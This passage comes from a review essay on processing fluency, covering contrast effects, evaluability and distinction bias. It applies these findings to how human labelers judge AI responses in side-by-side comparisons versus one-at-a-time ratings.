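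The evidence is weaker for unrelated photos. They made claims seem less true when all the other claims had no photo, and this effect was no longer significant when each person saw only one kind of claim. But the two estimates, −0.10 and −0.06, are close, so the experiments do not show that removing the comparison changed anything.

Unrelated photos also had no effect when related ones appeared in the same list. If people only compared each claim with the rest of the list, unrelated photos should have reduced belief most in that list, because some of the other claims were especially easy to process. Newman and colleagues suggest that the related photos encouraged people to look for a connection between every photo and its claim. Someone who saw a lizard beside a claim about thermometers might decide that both are long and thin. If they are right, changing the list changed how people read the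 items as well as the standard they used.

The role of ease is also less certain than the role of comparison. In the fourth experiment, people took about 300 milliseconds longer to respond when a claim had a photo, and whether the photo was related made little difference. Response times therefore gave no evidence that related photos made the claims easier. Newman and colleagues think people may also have searched the photos for support. One pilot participant accepted the claim about macadamia nuts because they "kind of look like peaches." But such a search does not by itself explain why the effect disappeared when every claim had a related photo.

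As with repetition, people may have adjusted their answers to keep a balance of true and false. In the last experiment, all three groups had average bias scores close to neutral, between −0.06 and 0.01. It is hard to tell from these scores whether the photos had no influence or each group adjusted its answers to offset that influence.

### A change in print contrast

Reber and Schwarz had 229 undergraduates judge a mixed list of 32 statements, some in highly visible blue or red and others in less visible green, yellow or light blue. The students judged the highly visible statements true more often. Because the list was mixed, they could have responded to the visibility of each statement or to its difference from the others.

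Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2007), in *Discrepant fluency increases subjective truth*, showed people a statement in high or low contrast after a series of statements whose contrast was either similar or different. People rated high-contrast statements as more likely to be true than low-contrast ones when the contrast changed, but contrast had no effect when it stayed much the same.

Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer*, used the same method with moral judgments. Participants read descriptions of acts such as a family eating its dead dog. They judged an act less wrong when its description was in high contrast and followed others in low contrast. Again there was no difference when the contrast stayed the same. People seem to have counted ease of reading in the act's favor, even though a clearer description could have made an offensive act more vivid and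 so seem worse.

Two more recent online studies cast doubt on these results. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, based both studies on the experiment by Hansen and colleagues and preregistered one of them. They varied how many statements in a row had the same contrast, and in one condition participants first calibrated the colors on their screens. Neither high contrast nor an unexpected change in contrast affected judgments of truth. Participants did read high-contrast statements faster, which suggests that the higher contrast made reading easier.

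When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published studies, the effect of color contrast on judgments of truth looked less robust than researchers had thought. Their own studies are stronger evidence against an effect of color contrast on belief than against an effect of comparison. Color contrast never affected judgments of truth in their studies, so there was no effect that a change in contrast could strengthen. The increase in reading speed may also have been too small for participants to notice. The result gives some reason for caution about the moral judgments too, because Laham and colleagues used the same manipulation, although Aktepe and Heck asked only about truth.

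The failure may matter less for AI responses, because two responses on a labeler's screen usually share a font and color and differ in how easy they are to process mainly because of their wording and organization. Repetition is a closer parallel, since it can make a statement's content easier to process as well as its appearance.

### Arguments that come more easily than expected

The standard can also come from a person's expectations about a task. People often favor a proposal more after thinking of a few arguments for it than after thinking of many. A few arguments come to mind easily, and people seem to take this ease as a sign that the case is strong. This finding may also involve a comparison within the task, since someone asked for eight arguments finds the first two easy and then notices the task getting harder, while someone asked for two stops before that happens.

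Hansen and Wänke (2008), in *It's the difference that counts*, varied both the ease of the task and the expectation. They asked people for two or eight arguments for or against allowing voting over the Internet. In one study this was the last of five tasks. The first four became steadily harder for some participants, who therefore expected the last to be hard, and steadily easier for others, who expected it to be easy. This produced four situations:

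| Earlier tasks | Two arguments | Eight arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Became harder | Easier than expected | About as hard as expected |
| Became easier | About as easy as expected | Harder than expected |

When the difficulty of the task was unexpected, people who had produced two supporting arguments favored online voting more than people who had produced eight, and people who had produced two opposing arguments favored it less than people who had produced eight. This usual effect did not appear when the task was as easy or hard as people expected.

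The surprise strengthened whichever side the arguments supported, which rules out a simple explanation based on mood. If a run of increasingly hard tasks merely made people favor online voting more, it would have done so whether they then argued for or against it.

In two other studies, Hansen and Wänke set the standard less openly, by priming participants with the idea of ease or difficulty.

An expectation can have the opposite effect when people never test it. In 1997, Wänke, Bohner and Jurkowitsch found that an advertising slogan improved attitudes toward a brand when it suggested that reasons to buy the brand were easy to find. Imagined ease seems to have had the same effect as real ease. If the same people had then struggled to list reasons, the slogan might have worsened their attitudes. Telling readers at the start of an AI response that the explanation is simple could affect them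 either way, depending on whether it turns out to be simple.

### From a list to a pair

In the model above, an easy and a hard item share a standard whether they appear as a pair or in a mixed list, so *X* cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other, and the remaining effect of ease is *b*. The experiments show that this effect can shrink to *b* − *c* when people lose the chance to compare, but not that *b* is larger when both items are on the screen at once.

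Whether these experiments predict a difference between pairwise labels and single-response ratings therefore depends on which responses each rater sees. Suppose a developer compares two equally accurate language models, one of which writes slightly more smoothly. If one group of raters scores only the first model's responses and another group scores only the second's, each group reads responses that are about equally easy to read. The smoother model should then gain little from its style. It would gain more if raters compared the two models' responses side by side.

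If each rater scores a shuffled mix of responses from two models, ease varies within the list that rater sees. Raters can notice that some responses are easier to read than others, even though they see only one at a time. Ease should therefore affect single ratings too, and the list experiments give no reason to expect a larger effect in pairs. A study that found pairwise labels more sensitive to ease would need to report how it assigned responses to the people giving single ratings.

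Ease of reading is harder to compare exactly across a stream of AI responses than across a list of trivia statements, because the statements are all single short sentences, while the responses differ in length and answer questions that vary widely in difficulty. A clear explanation of tax law may take more effort to read than a clumsy recipe, and a rater who sees the explanation alone may attribute the effort to the subject. A second explanation of the same law, shown beside the first, gives the rater a standard that holds the subject constant. This is a reason to expect ease to matter more in pairs, but none of the list experiments tests it.

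A pair also gives the reader fewer items from which to form a standard. Hansen and colleagues used a series of statements before the one whose contrast changed, whereas the second response in a pair follows only one other. If a standard takes several items to form, the one formed from a single response might be weak, although the reader can go back and compare the two directly. Aktepe and Heck varied the length of the series but found no effect of contrast at any length, so we can't tell from their studies how many items are needed.

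The effect of the unrelated photos depended on which other photos people saw, perhaps because related photos led people to look for connections. A second response could similarly change how someone reads the first. If the two disagree on a date, for example, the reader might check it instead of relying on how easy each response is to read.

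## Whether contrast changes the feeling of ease or the use made of it

An easy statement or picture tends to benefit more from its ease when other items in the list are harder. The harder items might make the easy one feel easier. They might instead leave the feeling unchanged but give people a reason to rely on it, or they might change only the number people pick on the rating scale.

This difference affects what ratings of AI responses mean when a rater sees only easy ones. If variation in ease changes only how people use the scale, that rater still thinks better of the responses for being easy, but the scores don't show it. If variation gives people a reason to rely on ease, ease has little effect on that rater's opinion. For liking, the evidence leans toward a change in how people use the feeling of ease, but they may instead be using the scale differently.

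### What each explanation predicts

Unkelbach and Greifeneder divide the influence of ease into three steps. People experience the ease, attribute it to something relevant to the judgment, and interpret what it means there. On the feeling explanation, the list affects the first step, so a clear picture feels clearer after blurred ones. On the use explanation, the list affects a later step, so the picture feels equally clear in any list, but people give its clarity more weight when the other pictures differ from it. On the scale explanation, neither the feeling nor the opinion changes, and people save the highest numbers for the best of what they are shown.

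| Explanation | Ratings of ease | Liking or belief, measured without a rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Easy and hard items differ more in a mixed list than between uniform lists | Ease matters more in a mixed list, in step with the feeling |
| Use | Easy and hard items differ equally in both | Ease matters more in a mixed list, although the feeling is the same |
| Scale | May shift like any other rating | Ease matters equally in both |

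Independent work supports separating the feeling of ease from its use. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, concluded that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people do not automatically interpret and use this ease. *When Fluency Signals Truth* describes Schwarz's proposal that people interpret the feeling using naive theories about what their own mental processing means, so different theories can lead them from the same feeling to different conclusions.

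### Clear and noisy drawings

Forster and colleagues measured both the feeling and the judgment. Their first experiment, which showed clear and noisy drawings to separate groups, had 64 participants. Their second, which showed everyone both kinds, had 33 new ones. Everyone rated how easy the drawings were to perceive, how much they liked them and how certain they were of their liking, all on seven-point scales. Averaged over the four exposure times, the ratings were:

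| Experiment | Rating | Noisy | Clear | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | Ease | 5.32 | 6.17 | 0.86 |
| Separate groups | Liking | 3.92 | 3.77 | −0.15 |
| Separate groups | Certainty | 5.36 | 5.73 | 0.37 |
| Same people | Ease | 5.20 | 6.72 | 1.52 |
| Same people | Liking | 3.23 | 4.26 | 1.03 |
| Same people | Certainty | 6.03 | 6.33 | 0.30 |

When separate groups saw the clear and noisy drawings, the clear ones felt easier (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was .20), but people did not like them significantly more (*p* = .389). When the same people saw both kinds, they liked the clear ones more, with an effect size of .31. Compared with the first experiment, liking rose by about half a point for clear drawings and fell by about 0.7 for noisy ones.

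Variation in ease sometimes shifts judgments in only one direction. When people predict how well they will remember words, they give lower predictions for words that are harder to read than the others, but their predictions for easier words are no higher than a neutral baseline. The difference between harder and easier words also disappears when all the words in a list are equally easy or hard to read.

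The samples were small, and Forster and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two experiments. The second group was older, with an average age of 31 against 23, and had a smaller share of women. The researchers also did not test whether clarity affected liking more in the second experiment than in the first, and finding a significant effect in only one experiment does not establish that the effects differ. In a rough test using their published statistics, the effect on liking was 1.18 points larger in the second experiment, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.8. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the differences between the samples might contribute to it.

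Another possibility is that people dislike grain and notice it more when some drawings lack it, in which case ease would have nothing to do with the result. Exposure time can help test this, because a longer exposure makes a drawing easier to perceive without changing it. In the second experiment, going from the shortest exposure to the longest raised ratings of ease by 0.30 and liking by 0.22, while removing the grain raised them by 1.52 and 1.03. In both cases, liking rose by about 0.7 points for each point of ease, as expected if people were responding to ease, but the evidence is weak because it consists of two ratios from 33 people.

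### Did the drawings feel different?

The gap in felt ease was wider when people saw both kinds of drawing, as the feeling explanation predicts. The estimated increase is 0.66 points, with a confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.2, using a calculation like the one for liking.

But felt ease does not explain the liking ratings. In the first experiment, the drawings shown longest felt 0.56 points easier than those shown most briefly, and people liked them 0.20 points more. At that rate, the clear group should have liked its drawings about 0.3 points more than the noisy group did. It liked them 0.15 points less, and the confidence interval for the difference has an upper limit of only 0.2. Noisy drawings also felt about as easy in the second experiment as in the first, yet people liked them much less, so something other than the feeling of ease must have changed.

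Forster and colleagues suggest that without clearer or noisier drawings for comparison, the feeling of ease was not salient enough for people to treat it as a valid basis for liking. They point out that in the first experiment, exposure time had a larger effect size for felt ease (.38) than clarity did (.20). These figures are hard to compare because exposure time varied within each person, and the effect size for such a variable leaves out stable differences between people. In rating points, clarity made the bigger difference. If salience explains the result, it must depend on experiencing a change in ease and not merely on the size of the difference.

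Drawing attention to ease did not seem to be enough to change how much participants liked the drawings. In the first experiment, some participants rated how easily they perceived the drawings before they rated liking, but the order of the two blocks made no detectable difference to the liking ratings.

The certainty ratings also give some support to the view that contrast changes how people use the feeling of ease. People who saw only clear drawings were more certain of their liking than people who saw only noisy ones, though the difference just missed significance (*p* = .059), and it was no larger when the same people saw both kinds. People may therefore have used ease to judge how sure they were, but not to judge what they liked.

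Neither experiment shows that the feeling of ease causes liking, since clarity and exposure time could affect ease and liking separately. Forster, Fabi and Leder (2015, *Do I really feel it?*) changed what people believed about their ease. They attached electrodes to participants' fingers and told them that a rising skin-response curve meant easy processing. They then showed a fake rising curve after a third of the drawings, a fake falling curve after another third and no curve after the rest. The 55 participants in the main analysis reported more ease (5.07 versus 4.61) and more liking (3.92 versus 3.72) after a rising curve than after a falling one.

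A rising curve might have suggested a higher rating whatever it stood for, so a second experiment reversed its meaning. People still liked drawings more after feedback that signaled easy processing, but the difference was about half as large as in the first experiment. The results suggest that a change in felt ease can change liking, at least among people who believe the feedback, since the researchers excluded those who did not. But each person saw both kinds of feedback, so the experiments cannot show whether felt ease would affect liking if people saw only one kind.

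### Why a change in ease might be more informative

Hansen and Wänke, who varied people's expectations in experiments on arguments for online voting, argue that contrast changes how people use the feeling of ease. In their view, context changes how informative the feeling is, because a change in ease is easier to notice than a steady level and more likely to mean that something in the surroundings has changed and needs a fresh look. They reject the comparison with lukewarm water that feels cold after hot water, where contrast changes the feeling itself.

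Their best evidence comes from the voting study. People who produced eight arguments reported more difficulty than people who produced two, but within each group the ratings were about the same whether or not people had expected the task to be easy. Their attitudes toward online voting reflected the ease or difficulty only when it was unexpected. Expectations thus changed the judgment without measurably changing the feeling. However, similar ratings do not prove that the feelings were identical, and participants may have inferred the task's difficulty from the number of arguments they had to produce.

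Hansen and Wänke also cite nonwords such as PHRAUG, which seemed more familiar than real words although people read them more slowly. This is weaker evidence, because reading speed is a poor measure of how easy something feels. Their argument from uniform lists of repeated statements has a similar problem, because nobody asked participants how easy the statements felt. Unkelbach and Greifeneder cite the same experiments as evidence about when people experience ease at all, and the result fits either interpretation.

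Hansen and Wänke concede that context may also change the feeling itself, and that this is hard to separate from a change in how people use the feeling. They also allow that the absolute level of ease may affect judgment. Experiments rarely isolate that level, because any attempt to make something easy or hard also moves it away from what people are used to. For example, a text in an awkward font is both hard to read and harder than the reader expected.

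### Could people merely be using the scale differently?

The same question arises outside research on ease. In *Contrast Effects in Consumer Judgments*, Lynch, Chakravarti and Mitra (1991) asked whether contrast changes consumers' mental representations or only how they anchor their rating scales.

Birnbaum (1999) reported that people who rated the size of the number 9 gave it a higher rating than other people gave to 221. People seemed to judge 9 against small numbers and 221 against large ones, so that 9 seemed large and 221 seemed small. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, traced the effect to the instructions and the original scale, which ran from 1 to 10. A difference in ratings between two groups can therefore come from the scale, and a scale could presumably also hide a real difference.

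The liking ratings for the drawings would fit such an account. The clear group averaged 3.77, the noisy group 3.92 and the people who saw both kinds 3.74. Participants may have centered their answers just below the middle of the scale and spread them out around that point, whatever drawings they saw. They did not do this when rating ease, since both groups in the first experiment gave high ratings and the clear group's were higher. But people can tell whether they saw an anchor clearly without comparing it with anything, while they may have no obvious starting point for rating how much they like a drawing of one.

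The voting study is harder to explain this way because its participants gave their attitude toward only one policy, and so presumably had no series of similar ratings to spread over the scale.

One way to tell the explanations apart is to check whether the order of items changes. Adjusting the scale can raise or lower every rating, but it should not make a person's second favorite the favorite. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* applies this reasoning to how other values in a set affect judgment. Earlier researchers had found that the set could reverse the order of similarity and attractiveness ratings, which implies that it sometimes changes how people see the items themselves.

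The same test would suit research on ease. In the model used earlier for truth,

*T* = *a* + *bE* − *cX*,

two items in one list share the standard *X*, so a change in *X* cannot alter which of them ranks higher. Only a change in *b*, the weight on ease, can do that. Suppose people see a charming but noisy drawing of a dog and a dull but clear drawing of a spoon, either in a list where most drawings are equally clear or in one where clarity varies widely. If the spoon overtakes the dog only in the second list, people must be giving ease more weight there. The result would favor the use explanation over a change in the scale, and over a simple form of the feeling explanation in which the list shifts how easy every item feels by the same amount.

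### Ease that matters without variation

Some experiments find effects of ease even when all the items in a list are equally easy. In *Fluency effects in recognition memory*, Lanska, Olds and Westerman (2014) varied ease between participants in one experiment and within participants in another. Forster and colleagues report that both perceptual and conceptual ease affected recognition to a similar degree in the two designs. This is evidence against a need for variation only if each person in the between-participants experiment saw items of a single level of ease. If the groups differed only in which kind of ease the experimenters varied, everyone still had easier and harder items to compare.

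Other recognition experiments suggest the opposite. People mistook ease for memory less when more of the test items were easy, and the usual manipulations had no effect when they varied only between participants.

An internal standard could explain why ease sometimes matters in a uniform list. Adults have read words all their lives and know roughly how easy a word should be to read, so an unusually easy word can exceed that expectation even if every other word in the test is just as easy. Most people have no such expectation for line drawings shown for a fifth of a second, so they may have to judge each one against the drawings they have just seen. Forster and colleagues similarly argue that internal standards are more plausible for memory and external ones for visual clarity.

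The kind of judgment may matter too. Vogel, Silva and colleagues, in *Truth Is in the Mind, but Beauty Is in the Eye*, propose that ease influences a judgment more when its source matches the question, as when people judge whether a statement is true and the ease comes from understanding it. A result about how much people like drawings may therefore be a poor guide to recognition or belief, whatever standard they use.

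### A standard that moves with experience

The standard may also change as people go through a list. Garcia-Marques, Silva and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Relative to what?* to explain why some researchers find a truth effect between a group that sees only repeated statements and a group that sees only new ones. In two experiments, the difference between such groups was largest for the first statements and then shrank. At first, repeated statements are easier to process than people expect, but after a run of them, people come to expect this ease.

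A simple rule shows how this could work. After each statement, the standard moves a fixed fraction λ of the way toward the ease the person has just experienced:

*X*ₙ₊₁ = *X*ₙ + λ(*E*ₙ − *X*ₙ).

Suppose both groups start with the same standard and repetition adds one unit of ease. The difference between their ratings of the *n*th statement is then

*b* − *c*[1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ⁻¹].

The difference starts at *b*, the full effect in a mixed list, and declines toward *b* − *c*. With the earlier estimates of 0.53 for *b* and 0.28 for *c*, and an arbitrary λ of 0.2, the difference would be 0.53 at the first statement, 0.36 at the fifth and 0.25 at the twentieth. It would average 0.44 over five statements but 0.32 over twenty. So researchers using short lists could find a truth effect between groups that researchers using long lists miss.

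The decline might have another cause. In *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, 60 participants' ratings of repeated statements also fell as the test went on. The researchers attribute this to the growing delay since participants first encountered the statements, which may reduce the ease that repetition brings. Ratings of new statements did not fall, though they should have if people had been comparing everything with a rising standard. Uniform lists can distinguish the two explanations. If the standard moves, people who see only new statements should get used to the difficulty and become less critical, so their ratings should rise. If the ease of repetition fades instead, there is no reason to expect ratings of new statements to change.

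A moving standard is also hard to reconcile with the ratings of ease for the drawings. Each participant rated 96 drawings, enough for a fast-moving standard to adjust. If felt ease depended only on such a standard, the clear and noisy groups should have ended up giving similar ratings, and the 0.86-point difference between their averages would be surprising. Perhaps people judge how easy a drawing is to see by ordinary eyesight, which a short experiment hardly changes, but decide how much they like it by comparing it with recent drawings. They may also have rated the noisy drawings as hard because they could see the grain, regardless of how easy the drawings felt to see.

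Ratings of ease at each position in a uniform list would help to settle this. One group could rate the truth of the statements and another their ease, with some people in each group seeing only repeated statements and the rest only new ones. If the difference in felt ease between repeated and new statements shrinks along with the difference in rated truth, the feeling is adapting. If people still find repeated statements easier but stop rating them truer, they have changed how they use either the feeling or the truth scale. A third group could bet small sums on the statements, which could help to tell those two explanations apart because a bet commits people to a belief in a way that a rating does not.

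If the standard also shifts for people who score AI responses one at a time, a smoothly written response should gain most from its style early in a rater's work. Scores collected from many new raters would then depend more on ease than scores for the same responses from a few experienced raters.

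## Choosing between two items seen together

The list experiments don't show what happens when people see both items at once. Researchers have studied this mainly with consumer goods and job candidates, and found that seeing options together rather than separately can reverse which one people value more.

Their work supports opposite predictions about whether seeing a second AI response makes ease count more or less. The direction probably depends on whether the responses differ in substance in a way the reader can assess. Separate experiments with pairs of names show that ease can influence a choice, although people seem to rely on ease alone only about a fifth of the time.

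### Two used dictionaries

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary with a budget of $10 to $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and named a price for each, while others saw only one.

Students who saw both dictionaries offered an average of $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller one. Students who saw only one offered an average of $20 if it was the larger and $24 if it was the smaller. The difference between the last two prices could have arisen by chance (*p* = .10), but the change in preference between the two conditions was highly significant.

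Hsee argues that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Students who saw one dictionary therefore based their price mainly on the cover, while those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries. An attribute's evaluability is how well a person can judge a particular value of it without a comparison. According to the evaluability hypothesis, when people see options together, attributes that are hard to judge alone gain influence relative to those that are easy to judge alone.

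The hypothesis also predicted how 112 students would set salaries for two programmers. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in a language called KY. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw both offered more to the experienced programmer ($33,200 against $31,200), but students who saw only one offered more if that programmer had the higher grades ($32,700 against $26,800). Those who saw only one also rated, from 1 to 4, how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant. These ratings averaged 3.7 for the grade average and 2.1 for the number of programs. Hsee measured evaluability separately from the reversal it was supposed to explain, whereas researchers on surprise and familiarity have seldom measured expected ease separately from the effects they use it to explain.

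Hsee could also make the reversal disappear. In another experiment, 202 students priced two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound, but only some learned that most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee and colleagues give the average prices:

| Information about distortion | How students saw the players | 5 discs, low distortion | 20 discs, high distortion |
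|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | Alone | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew the range of distortion, they valued the player with less distortion more highly, even when they saw only one player. Knowing the range had much the same effect as seeing a second player.

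### How knowledge changes a judgment made alone

Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score on an unfamiliar exam. Some knew only that higher scores were better, some also knew the average score, and others knew the best and worst scores instead.

| What students knew about the exam | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
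| Higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without further information, students gave all four scores similar ratings. When they knew the average, they could tell good scores from bad ones but hardly distinguished 1,300 from 1,400. They clearly distinguished those two only when they knew the range.

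A person reading a single AI response may be like the students who knew only the average. The reader has some idea of how easy an ordinary response is to read and can tell that this one is easier, but perhaps not by how much. Separate readers could then give two easy-to-read responses the same score even though one is easier to read than the other.

### Why a second response might make ease count more

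If so, ease is like the number of dictionary entries, in that a second response gives the reader something to compare the first with. Mantonakis and colleagues similarly note that few people can name a musical note they hear on its own, but that naming one is much easier after hearing another.

Ease may be especially hard to grade in a single response because it is partly a feeling. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, say that the more people judge by feeling instead of calculation, the less they respond to differences of degree. They tend to sort single values into good and bad. *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* also argues that judgments based on feelings depend more on reference points and less on amounts. On this view, a person would notice a small difference between two easy responses only when reading both.

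Comparison may not make accuracy easier to judge in the same way. The evaluability hypothesis assumes that people know which direction is better, as they do with the number of entries in a dictionary. A reader who finds different dates for the same event in two responses learns that at least one is wrong, but not which. If the reader cannot check, accuracy stays as hard to judge as before, while ease becomes easier to judge. If the responses are equally accurate, the comparison has no difference in accuracy to reveal. In either case, ease should gain influence relative to accuracy.

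### Why a second response might make ease count less

But ease might be more like the torn cover, because people feel it as they read and may not need a second response to interpret it. Forster and colleagues found that people who saw only clear drawings gave higher ratings for ease of perception than people who saw only noisy ones.

Substance, by contrast, can be very hard to judge in a response seen alone. A smooth response about tax law may seem complete until the reader sees another response that mentions an important exception the first left out. The comparison would then give completeness more weight, as it did the number of entries, and the smoother response could lose.

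Hsee (1998) found that people who judged one dinnerware set at a time valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Similarly, a few clumsy sentences might spoil a reader's impression of a thorough response read alone, but the reader might notice how much it adds when comparing it with a shorter one.

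People may also find it harder to justify choosing on the basis of ease when they can see a better reason. Hsee's 1996 paper discusses an experiment by Irwin and colleagues in which people would pay more for cleaner air in Denver than for a better video recorder when they considered both, but more for the recorder when they considered each alone. Hsee offers "elastic justification" as a possible explanation but did not test it. The idea is that considerations that are hard to justify influence people more when they are unsure what they ought to do. Labelers are less sure when they see a single response than when they see a pair. If they see that only one of two responses mentions the tax exception, they would have trouble justifying a preference for the other on the grounds that it reads better.

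Even if this argument is right, ease may not lose influence in absolute terms. Hsee wrote in 1996 that an attribute that is easy to judge alone has less impact when people see the options together. In a later review, Hsee and colleagues made the more cautious claim that such an attribute gains less from the comparison than a harder one does. Ease could therefore matter less relative to completeness and still decide the choice between two equally complete responses.

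### Which pairs fit each prediction

The two arguments apply mainly to different pairs of responses. The first is more convincing when the responses are equally good, or differ in accuracy in a way the reader cannot check, because comparing them helps the reader judge ease but does little to help them judge accuracy. The second is more convincing when one response plainly contains something useful that the other lacks. A study that averaged over both kinds of pair might find no overall change in the influence of ease, even if seeing the responses together increased it for one kind and reduced it for the other.

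People found a single CD player easy to judge when they knew the usual range of distortion, and labelers who have read hundreds of responses could similarly learn the usual range of reading ease. An experienced labeler might therefore distinguish smooth responses from very smooth ones when scoring them one at a time, so seeing a second response alongside would add less information.

This is compatible with the idea of a moving standard, in which labelers who keep reading smooth responses come to expect smoothness and stop rewarding it. The two ideas involve different kinds of experience. Labelers who read only smooth responses learn what is normal but not the range, while those who read responses that vary widely in smoothness learn both. Experience could therefore make single ratings less or more sensitive to ease, depending on what the labeler has read.

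### Small differences that matter mainly during the comparison

A labeler often compares two responses, while a user usually receives only one. Hsee and Zhang studied a similar mismatch between choosing and experiencing. They define distinction bias as the tendency to overestimate, when comparing options, how much their differences will matter to someone who experiences only one.

In their first experiment, 249 students imagined trying to sell a book of their own poems on campus. One group considered four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, from 1 to 9. Each of the other four groups considered only one figure. The average ratings were:

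| People who bought the book | Students who considered all four figures | Students who considered one figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Going from 80 buyers to 240 raised predicted happiness by 5.2 points among students who saw all the figures, but by only 0.7 points between the groups that each saw one. The pattern reversed for the step from no buyers to 80, which raised predicted happiness by 1.7 points among students who saw all the figures and by 5.0 points between the groups that saw one. Hsee and Zhang distinguish differences of degree, such as 80 buyers against 240, from differences of kind, such as none against some. They expect people who compare options to exaggerate differences of degree but not differences of kind. When the experiment used grades from A to D instead of sales, the two sets of ratings were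 almost identical, presumably because students know very well what a grade means.

The poem ratings also fit a simpler explanation. Students who saw all four figures may have spread their answers over the nine-point scale, giving 80 buyers a low number so that they could give 240 a high one.

Another of Hsee and Zhang's experiments partly avoids this problem because people chose between recalling a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate and recalling a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. The share was the same even among 55 people whom the researchers told to pick whatever would make other students happiest. Yet students who received one option without knowing about the other were much happier recalling a success, averaging 2.41 on a scale from −4 to +4, against −0.71 for those who recalled a failure. The size of the chocolate made no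 detectable difference to how much these students enjoyed it.

Replications have had mixed results. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments with 824 online participants. The poem result, which concerned an imagined event, held up. The other experiment, which used a real if trivial task, had originally compared people's predictions about reading lists of 10 or 25 pleasant or unpleasant words with how others felt after reading them. In the replication, people copied and pasted the words, and those who compared the tasks did not consistently exaggerate the effect of the longer lists. FORRT's online catalog of replications lists no other attempt in its entry *Distinction Bias*, so the chocolate experiment still needs one.

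If distinction bias applies to AI responses, a slight difference in ease of reading could decide a pairwise label but barely matter to a user who reads only the winning response. A difference between a readable response and a nearly unreadable one should matter to both the labeler and the user. The bias could equally lead a labeler to overvalue other small differences, such as one extra example or a slightly longer list of sources. The experiments also tested predictions of happiness, whereas a labeler might be judging correctness, which can matter a great deal even to users who never notice an error.

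### Choosing the name that comes to mind faster

Research on names provides more direct evidence that ease influences choices between two items. In 2005, Schooler and Hertwig proposed the fluency heuristic, a rule people might use to decide which of two things is larger, richer or more successful. Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008) explain in *Fluency Heuristic* that it applies when a person recognizes both names but retrieves one from memory more easily. The person then infers that this one has the higher value.

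For example, a German student comparing the populations of San Francisco and San Antonio has probably heard of San Francisco far more often and will recognize it faster. The heuristic then gives the wrong answer, because San Antonio has more people. It can still be useful because people tend to hear more about large cities than small ones.

The difference in ease has to be large enough to notice. *The limited use of the fluency heuristic* (Pohl, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2016) reports that Schooler and Hertwig ran a pretest and set the threshold at a difference of 100 milliseconds in retrieval time. Researchers cannot observe retrieval, so they show people one name at a time and record how long each person takes to say whether they recognize it. This time also includes reading the name and pressing a key. In a separate task, people see the names in pairs and choose the one with the higher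 value.

In one experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, people chose the name they recognized faster in 63%, 68% or 74% of the pairs where the heuristic applied, depending on the topic. These percentages overstate how often people rely on ease of recognition, because someone might choose a city for its international airport and also happen to recognize its name quickly.

In 2011, Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl introduced a statistical model to separate these possibilities. One of its parameters, *s*, is the probability that a person chooses the faster name because of the difference in ease alone. Pohl and colleagues applied the model to 21 data sets and found that *s* was typically about 0.2.

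A calculation shows how this can fit with the much higher percentages. Suppose the faster name is the right answer 57% of the time and a person's knowledge gives the right answer 65% of the time, both close to averages that Pohl and colleagues report. If the two are otherwise unrelated, someone who uses only knowledge will choose the faster name when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

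0.57 × 0.65 + 0.43 × 0.35 = 0.52

of the pairs. If the person relies on ease alone in a fifth of the pairs and on knowledge in the rest, the share rises to

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.62.

So someone can choose the name they recognize faster in nearly two thirds of pairs while relying on ease alone in only a fifth. The true share could be higher still if people know more about the names they recognize quickly.

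Pohl and colleagues checked whether common experimental procedures had made the estimate too low. People had sometimes seen the same names in as many as 24 pairs, which could have made all the names easy to retrieve and reduced the differences between them. But the average estimate was 0.23 when people first saw the names in a pair and 0.20 when they last did, with no consistent decline across studies. Raising the threshold did not change the estimate much either. In earlier work that considered differences of up to a full second, the highest estimate was 0.31.

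People also seem to use ease more when it is relevant to the question. In two of the data sets, people compared celebrities either by success or by age. The estimates were between 0.22 and 0.25 for success and zero for age. Fame is a reasonable clue to success but a poor one to age, so these results are consistent with selective use, though the model fitted the age data badly.

People seldom rely on ease alone, perhaps partly because they often know something more useful. Choosing by that knowledge was more accurate than choosing by ease in 16 of the 21 data sets. Other researchers have suggested that people use the heuristic mostly when they recognize both names but know nothing else about them. If the same is true of AI responses, ease should matter most to labelers who cannot check the content, and less to someone like a tax lawyer comparing two answers about tax.

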